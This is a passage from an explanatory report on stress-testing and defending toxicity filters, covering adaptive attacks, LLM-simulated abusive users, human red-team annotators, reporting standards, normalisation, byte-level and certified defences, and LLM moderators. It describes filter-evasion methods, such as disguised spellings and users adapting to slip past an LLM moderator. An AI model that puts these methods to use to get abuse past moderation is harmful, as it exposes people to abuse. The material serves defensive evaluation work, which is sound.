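### Defences that had already passed adaptive tests

Developers can also run a weak adaptive test and conclude too much from it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 machine-learning conference. They got past six completely and one partially, under the conditions each defence's developers had set.

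Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 recent defences, most of them for image classifiers, and defeated them all. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a comparable classifier without the defence. The developers of 12 defences accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

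Nearly all 13 defences had already passed an adaptive test of some kind. Often, the developers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without figuring out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem was how developers tested their defences rather than a lack of tools.

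These results don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas. The attackers also had full knowledge of each model, which few people who post comments have. But the developers had the same knowledge and still missed the weaknesses. In October 2025, another team reported the same pattern for 12 defences of language models. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

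Developers of toxicity filters are also tempted to stop testing when a familiar attack fails. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attacks used to train it, which several of the retraining experiments described earlier did. They also recommend testing with varied attacks rather than many similar ones.

### Can a program replace the human tester?

Programs such as ToxicTrap, described earlier, already adapt by choosing each edit according to the filter's response. But they can only make the kinds of edit their developers gave them, so a program limited to altered spellings will never try a new use of emoji. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. Language models could not do much of that work then, but researchers have since begun to use them as simulated testers.

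*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) used language models to play abusive Reddit users. Each simulated user had a biography, interests and a way of causing trouble, such as bringing up a sensitive subject to provoke a reaction. The model read a real discussion thread and added a harmful comment in character. The researchers generated 3,000 comments with each of three models and ran four filters on them: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and two versions of Llama Guard.

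| Comments | Average share caught by the four filters |
|---|---|
| Simulated trolling | 13.5% |
| Two existing collections of trolling | 24.2% and 28.7% |
| Simulated abuse | 31.1% |
| Existing collection with the same categories of abuse | 63.2% |
| Five existing collections of hate speech | 69.4% to 94.4% |

The simulated comments were clearly harder to catch, even though the researchers used a threshold of 0.2, which flags more comments than the usual 0.5. But trolling is not always toxic. For example, one comment used to guide the simulated trolls dismissed a forthcoming game as "vaporware", and there is little in that for a toxicity filter to flag. This is probably partly why the existing trolling collections also had low detection rates.

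People recognised most of the simulated trolling comments as harmful. Five annotators judged whether 100 comments were harmful, half of them deliberately harmless, and were right 88.8% of the time on average. Two language models judged 96.8% of the trolling comments harmful. These results suggest that the trolling comments were harmful in some sense, but they don't show that each one broke the rule the filter enforces.

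The comments were about as varied as the most varied existing collections. They scored 0.920 on a measure of the average difference in meaning between two comments, compared with 0.923 and 0.932 for the two trolling collections and 0.599 to 0.893 for the other six. The new comments also covered a larger area on a two-dimensional map than any of the eight collections, but such maps distort distances. Comments written without the invented biographies and strategies were more repetitive.

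The simulated users never learned whether a filter had caught their comments, and they chose strategies from a list the researchers had fixed in advance, so their comments form a new fixed collection rather than an adaptive test. This can still be useful, because a tester can generate comments that no developer has used to train a filter.

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who adapt. Two language models tried to exchange information while a third moderated, checking each exchange and ending the conversation if it found a violation. Between conversations, the simulated users revised their approach, keeping what had worked and combining or varying it. They also had to make themselves understood, and the researchers compared each user's interpretation of the conversation.

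Over successive rounds, the conversations lasted longer before the moderator stepped in, and the users conveyed their information more accurately. A study with 40 people supported the dialogues' relevance to real life. However, the scenarios were a password game and an illegal pet sale, not abuse, and the moderator was another language model rather than a deployed filter. The reader was also a language model, so the experiment does not show how many human readers would have understood the wording.

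Researchers could combine the two approaches by having simulated users attack a test copy of a real filter, see its decisions and invent new strategies. People would then have to check that the resulting text was still abusive and understandable, as they do for other automated searches.

### Who the human testers are

The human tests relied on small groups of annotators. Vidgen and colleagues had 20, Kirk and colleagues had 10, and Goldzycher and colleagues had seven, with two more for the last round. A classifier can learn the habits of individual annotators instead of learning to recognise abuse. Vidgen and colleagues noticed this in their second round, when their classifier did well on entries by people who had also written its training entries, but substantially worse on entries by other annotators. They then made sure that about half of each test set came from new people.

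Small teams of annotators also run out of ideas. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators began to reuse one sentence, changing the name of the group in it, until the researchers banned the practice. Kirk and colleagues warn that tired annotators may start to write unrealistic or easy examples. Goldzycher and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving annotators prompts, such as translated English examples or existing entries to rewrite with the opposite label.

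The researchers also found an easy way to look for false alarms. They ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, which rarely print hate speech, and it flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of these and found only 48 hateful. But when the researchers added only such sentences to the training data, 800 in all, the share of direct threats that the classifier caught fell by 27 percentage points.

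Paid testers also differ from the people who try to get past filters in daily life. Of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, 70% had a postgraduate degree and 55% had been targets of online abuse. Goldzycher and colleagues' annotators were students or university staff with some knowledge of computational linguistics. Such people may be better than most users at guessing how a classifier works, but they have less reason to persist and don't belong to the communities where new code words arise. A paid tester also writes for a colleague who will check the label, whereas an abusive user may write for one person who shares a private joke or a history with them. An operator therefore can't tell from the fooling rates what share of real abuse gets through.

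### The cost, and what happens after publication

Goldzycher and colleagues describe this way of collecting examples as potentially "slow and costly". Their first seven annotators worked 30 hours each, which would come to £3,360 at the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid. That sum is small for a large platform, but it leaves out training, supervision, expert review and the software that lets annotators query a model and get a quick answer. The operator also has to look after annotators who spend their working days reading and writing abuse, and has to pay again whenever the filter changes enough to need a new test.

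Once published, the entries become another fixed collection for the next team, with the drawbacks described earlier. For example, developers can train models on it, as the makers of Kirk and colleagues' starting model did.

Reusing the entries also makes comparisons unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied test sets that researchers had made harder by using a particular model to help select examples. The sets were harder for other models too, but the models' ranking could change greatly depending on which one was used for selection. The selection method studied most closely also tended to select examples whose labels people disagreed about. In smaller experiments on sets that people had written to fool a model, that model scored disproportionately badly.

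To compare two filters more fairly, an operator should give each its own testers, with the same instructions, time and number of tries. If people attack only one filter and the operator then runs the other on the text they wrote, the other will probably look better even if the two are equally robust.

### What an adaptive test should report

An attack success rate from an adaptive test means little unless the report also describes the conditions the testers worked under, starting with their access to the model. Athalye and colleagues suggest stating whether the attacker knows the model's design, weights, training method and training data, and whether queries return scores or only decisions. For a toxicity filter, the report should also state whether testers could practise on a copy or a similar model.

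Carlini and colleagues say that developers should assume an attacker knows how a defence works. A developer may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from queries. A list of blocked words fails the second condition, because users can discover the words by trying them.

The number of queries also matters. Athalye and colleagues, writing about image classifiers, object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing effort, but a limit on queries is realistic for a comment filter if the operator enforces it. Even so, a test with ten tries per person doesn't show how often users would succeed if the site allowed a thousand or if they pooled their results. Reporting the success rate at several numbers of tries is better. If testers get 10% of texts through within 10 tries, 18% within 20 and 31% within 40, the rate is still climbing, so 31% is only a minimum.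 Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for automated attacks, doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed.

Effort includes the number of testers, their experience, the hours they worked and the kinds of attack they tried, even those that failed. If the testers were told to concentrate on spelling, a low success rate is little evidence of how well the filter handles code words. The report should also state who judged whether the successful texts were still abusive and how often the judges agreed. It should give the false positive rate before and after any retraining, because Dinan and colleagues' classifier became harder to fool partly by flagging more text.

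Finally, the report needs a date and, where possible, the version of the filter. Vidgen and colleagues state that their annotators wrote the entries between 21 September 2020 and 14 January 2021. For a service like Perspective, which changed without notice, the date may be the only way to tell which model was tested.

An operator can report most of this in a short statement. For example, it might write that in March 2026, 20 trained testers who saw only the filter's decisions had 40 tries for each of 500 abusive messages. They got 31% of the messages through in a form that at least two of three judges still found abusive, while the filter flagged 2% of ordinary harmless comments. Readers could then see which users the testers resemble, and another team could repeat the test on the next version of the filter.

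## Can a defence cover a whole family of edits without listing them?

People can invent disguises faster than developers can collect examples of them, so some defences try to handle unlisted edits by changing how the filter reads text. Developers can clean up the spelling before scoring, build a model that reads letters instead of words, prove that small edits can't change the label, or use a language model that can already read the disguise.

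### Cleaning up the spelling first

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter scores it. A normaliser might strip accents, replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, delete full stops inside words and correct misspellings. Suppose a normaliser N completely undoes a family of edits. Then for every text x and every edit e in that family,

N(e(x)) = N(x), so f(N(e(x))) = f(N(x)).

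The filter's score is the same whichever edit the user chooses. The 131,072 forms of "stupid" counted earlier, made with look-alikes and full stops, would all turn back into "stupid", so nobody would need to collect them. In the ANTHRO study, for example, BERT withstood most of VIPER's accented letters by stripping the accents.

The drawback is that the filter must give the same score to any two texts that N turns into the same text, even if one is harmless. Stripping accents turns the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"). Deleting punctuation inside words repairs "st.upid" but turns "he'll" into "hell". If the normaliser also removes spaces, a word list will find "kill" in "desk illustration". An operator can score both the original and the normalised text and act on the higher score. This still catches everything the filter caught before, but it also produces the false alarms from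 both versions.

Some edits also discard information that a fixed table of replacements can't restore. A "1" may stand for "i" or "l". Chinese writers sometimes shorten words to their Pinyin initials, and in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) note that "SR" can mean either "kill someone" or "birthday". Only the surrounding words can show which the writer meant, which is why Kurita and colleagues' denoising model used context. A normaliser also does nothing about families of edits it has no rule for, such as code words.

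### Reading bytes instead of word pieces

Most language models first split text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Stupid" may be a single piece, while "st.upid" breaks into several short pieces that rarely occur in insults. A model that takes characters as input, or the bytes that encode them, still receives most of the original word unchanged. "Idi0t" shares four of its five bytes with "idiot". Replacing the "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it puts two bytes in place of one, but the other four still match.

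Jigsaw rebuilt Perspective on this principle. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the design:

1. The model converts each byte of the comment into a list of numbers.
2. At each position, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and rates how useful each block size is there.
3. It blends the blocks according to their ratings, then merges neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence.
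4. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, processes the shortened sequence, and a final layer produces the toxicity score.

Training adjusts the ratings along with the rest of the model, so the model learns its own way of grouping letters. It first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments. The researchers then trained it on 38 million labelled comments.

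On test comments in 12 languages, the standard version of the byte model averaged 0.910, compared with 0.840 for a word-piece model more than twice its size. Most of this gain came from languages other than English. In Korean the byte model scored 0.938 and the word-piece model 0.855, but in English the word-piece model was slightly ahead, at 0.982 to 0.977. Lees and colleagues report that their model also matched or beat strong alternatives on deliberately disguised comments, though they describe work on such attacks as ongoing.

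The technique for grouping bytes comes from *Charformer* (2021), in which character-level models outperformed a word-piece model on two toxicity datasets. One dataset was the Wikipedia comments, whose writers had little reason to disguise anything, so the result is better evidence about handling ordinary misspellings than about resisting evasion.

Reading bytes makes similar spellings easier for a model to recognise, but doesn't guarantee that it will catch every edit. The model still has to learn from examples that "idi0t" is an insult, and a sound-alike or a code word may share few bytes with the word it replaces. Perspective missed about a third of the *NoisyHate* sentences around the time of the redesign, though it is unclear which version the researchers tested.

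### Proving that small edits can't change the label

Certified robustness provides a proof that no edit to a given text within a stated limit can change the filter's label, including edits that nobody has thought of yet. The limit is usually an edit distance, counted in words or characters.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains such a guarantee by deleting words at random. It adapts the method from *RS-Del* (2023) and extends it to more than two labels. The program makes many copies of a text and deletes each word in each copy with probability p. A classifier labels what is left of every copy, and the program returns the most common label.

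To see why this limits an attacker, suppose someone replaces r words. A copy that has lost all r of those words is the same whether it came from the original text or the edited one. The chance of losing all of them is pʳ, so the edit can affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. In the worst case, the winning label loses that share of the vote and the runner-up gains it. If the winner had a share a of the vote and the runner-up a share b, the label is safe as long as

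a − (1 − pʳ) ≥ b + (1 − pʳ).

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = log_p(1 − (a − b)/2), rounded down.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of added, removed and replaced words.

Suppose the program deletes 90% of the words in each copy, and 90% of the copies come out as toxic and 10% as harmless. Then 1 − (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.6, and the logarithm of 0.6 to base 0.9 is 4.85, so the guarantee covers four edits. After four edits, toxic still has at least 55.6% of the vote. After five, its share could fall to 49.0%, and the label could flip.

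Any change to a single word counts as one edit, so a radius of one covers every respelling of "stupid" that contains no spaces. Each added space creates another word, so writing "s t u p i d" takes six edits, one to replace the original word and five to add the others.

Deleting more words allows a larger radius, but the classifier then has to judge a text from very few of its words. Even when every copy gets the same label, the radius can't exceed 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% or 13 at 95%. The table shows the results on five kinds of text.

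| Text | Average length in words | Words deleted | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

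The program estimates the votes from a sample of copies, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The defence also helped against real attacks that went beyond the certified radius. On film reviews, a word-replacement attack cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 8%, but the smoothed classifier's only to 54%.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raised the radius by deleting a larger share of words from longer texts. On spam, the average radius rose from 5.0 words to 12.4, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorted into five levels of sentiment, the average radius stayed below one word.

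A full certificate for one comment takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, or roughly two seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. One processor could handle the 11,000 comments a day that *The New York Times* was reviewing in 2017. Perspective's 500 million daily requests would need about 11,600 processors. A site that wanted only the smoothed label, without the proof, could run the classifier fewer times.

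### Guarantees for single characters

Counting character edits instead of word edits measures small misspellings more finely. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much the classifier's output can change when someone edits one character. If the top two labels' scores differ by g, and each edit can narrow that gap by at most G, then the label is safe for g/G edits, rounded down. With G = 1 and g = 2.3, it is safe for two edits. The proof takes one run of the classifier and no sampling.

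The best version classified 74.8% of news items correctly. Its label was provably safe against any one-character edit for 38.8% of all items, and against any two for 13.9%. The researchers also tried every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, and found that 62.1% of the items survived them all. The proof therefore missed more than a third of the items that were safe. The method also works only for a simple kind of neural network, not for the Transformers behind most current filters. Shorter texts were harder to verify, so the method may work less well on comments, which are often short.

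### Why a short insult is hard to certify

None of these three studies tested toxic comments, and the deletion method seems badly suited to them. In "You are an idiot", deleting 90% of the words removes "idiot" from nine copies in ten and leaves about two thirds of the copies blank. The classifier could get a toxic majority by labelling blank text toxic, but then it would flag nearly every short comment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with film reviews, where a single adjective can decide the sentiment. In spam and fake news, the evidence is usually spread over many words.

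The deeper problem is that the number of edits is a poor measure of meaning, and a better method of proof would not change that. "You are an artist" is one word away from "You are an idiot", so a filter that guarantees a toxic label for everything within one word edit of the insult must also flag the compliment. "There is nothing between your ears" keeps the insult's meaning but is six edits away. Any radius large enough to include that sentence also includes the compliment. The *AdaptDel* paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

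### Language models that can read the disguise

If a language model can already read disguised text, developers may not need a large set of perturbations to train a filter. This is the strongest argument against building such sets, and current models' high scores on HateCheck support it, at least in English.

Yang and colleagues' Chinese benchmark is a harder test. They started with 2,533 toxic sentences and used eight kinds of edit to disguise the abusive words, changing about 28% of the characters. Four native speakers rated the edited sentences for readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped those below 3, leaving 20,087 sentences. Nine language models then judged whether each one was toxic.

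| Edit | Readability | Average share caught by the nine models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | 72–92% |
| Traditional characters for simplified ones | 4.5 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Words spelled out in Pinyin | 4.4 | 79% | 60–94% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% | 64–90% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74% | 58–90% |
| Characters split into parts | 3.5 | 69% | 56–83% |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 69% | 60–86% |
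| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 57% | 42–79% |
| Characters that sound the same | 4.2 | 51% | 39–68% |

People found sound-alike characters easier to read than most of the other disguises, yet the models missed about half of them. In one example, GPT-4o did not flag a sentence calling someone a "Korean rocket", which sounds like the Chinese word for "traitor". Traditional characters, which are common in ordinary writing, caused almost no trouble.

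These figures come from a prompt in Chinese. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompt in English, its average on the disguised texts fell from 73% to 44%. An operator who writes a rule in one language and applies it to posts in another could lose a lot of recall.

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better. HateCheck doesn't show how much better, because its English respellings are simpler than most of these edits.

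### What ten examples did

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the models, either by putting ten examples of an edit in the prompt or by fine-tuning on ten examples, which means training the model further and changing its weights.

| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters caught | Pinyin initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59% | 51% | 73% | 2.7% |
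| Ten examples in the prompt | 87% | 92% | 88% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning made the model flag eleven times as many harmless sentences. In one of them, the writer admired a person who ran five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break. Using 20 or 40 examples didn't help. Adding equal numbers of edited harmless texts might help, since it mostly fixed the same problem in classifiers trained on TaeBench.

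Yang and colleagues warn that both fine-tuning and adding examples to the prompt make models overcorrect, but their false positive rates support this mainly for fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by just over one percentage point, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2.2% to 2.5%. The stronger evidence against the prompt method is that the models often gave the right label for the wrong reason. By the researchers' measure, GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted 73% of the split characters even with examples in its prompt. It once read the split character for "monkey" as "dog". A model that guesses from a text's odd appearance may mislabel a harmless post that looks equally odd.

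These results weaken the case for huge training sets, since ten examples in a prompt helped a great deal. Testers still need examples of every family of edits, because the models' recall varied widely between edits.

### Cost and speed

A language model also costs more to run than an ordinary classifier. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The standard version of Perspective's byte model has 102 million, which its developers chose to keep responses fast. Suppose a language model costs $0.10 per million word pieces, and the rule and comment together come to 500 word pieces. A newspaper checking 11,000 comments a day would then pay 55 cents a day. A service as busy as Perspective was, checking 500 million a day, would pay $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year.

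Operators can save money by sending the language model only the comments that a cheaper filter scores as uncertain. But the cheaper filter gives a well-disguised toxic comment a low score, so the comment never reaches the language model, which could have detected it. Operators could reduce this problem by also forwarding any comment that a normaliser changes substantially.

### When every word is spelled correctly

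Handling odd spellings better does not help a filter that misclassifies a plainly spelled sentence. Perspective's errors on Alexiou and Mertoguno's negated comments are false alarms rather than evasions, caused by a failure to handle meaning. A normaliser would leave "not an idiot" unchanged. A certificate would make the problem worse, because adding "not" is a single edit, and a guarantee covering that edit would require the filter to keep the wrong label.

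Alexiou and Mertoguno's solution is a program that wraps around the filter. It splits a comment into phrases, has the filter score each one, and changes the score s of a negated toxic phrase to 1 − s. It then averages the scores, weighting each phrase by its number of words. In the climate comment from the University of Washington test, "not an idiot" scored 0.93 on its own, which the program changed to 0.07. The whole comment's score fell from 0.8 to about 0.1.

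This method classified 82% of the negated comments in one test set and 87% in the other as non-toxic. Replacing negated words with their opposites worked much less well, at 37–42%, partly because many insults have no opposite.

The test counted every negated comment as harmless, so a program that let everything through would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often the wrapper would let real abuse through. For example, the "not" in "You are not just an idiot, you are a liar" doesn't negate the insult, but a rule that reverses the score of "not just an idiot" would make the insult look milder.

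### Who bears the false positives

Developers can easily mistake a change in how much a filter flags for an improvement in how well it tells toxic comments from harmless ones. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* presents a defence that requires no retraining. It switches off some of a classifier's attention heads, which control how the model combines information from different words. The researchers attacked several classifiers by replacing words until the label changed, then looked for the heads whose removal undid the most damage. Switching off two heads in RoBERTa raised its accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments from zero to 73% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.6 percentage points.

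But only about 8% of those ordinary comments were toxic. When the researchers varied the mix, the loss of accuracy rose from 1.7 points with 10% toxic comments to 36.9 points with 90%. These figures imply that recall fell by about 41 points and the false positive rate by about 3. The attack had also made the classifier flag harmless comments, so flagging fewer comments overall would correct many of those errors. This probably accounts for much of the apparent robustness.

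The benefit also varied with the group mentioned. Switching off two heads raised BERT's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments by 57.5 points when they mentioned white people and 49.7 points when they mentioned Black people. On ToxiGen's machine-written statements, the gain ranged from 9.8 points for those about Chinese people to more than 40 for those about Native Americans. Some groups had fewer than 30 attacked texts, so the most extreme results are unreliable.

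These figures measure recovery from an attack but don't show whose harmless comments a stricter filter would flag. The paper cites earlier findings that classifiers disproportionately flag comments about marginalised groups, and tightening such a filter can widen the gap. Suppose it wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments in general and 12% of those that mention being gay, and a stricter setting raises these rates to 6% and 18%. If the errors are independent, someone who posts ten harmless comments would see their chance of at least one wrongful flag rise from 34% to 46% at the general rate, and from 72% to 86% if all ten mention being gay.

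A filter that treats odd spelling as a sign of toxicity also affects people who disguise words in harmless posts because they fear removal. Ordinary test collections contain few such posts. To measure a new defence's effect on these writers, an operator has to collect harmless posts with disguised wording and compare the false positive rates for these and for ordinary harmless posts before and after the change.
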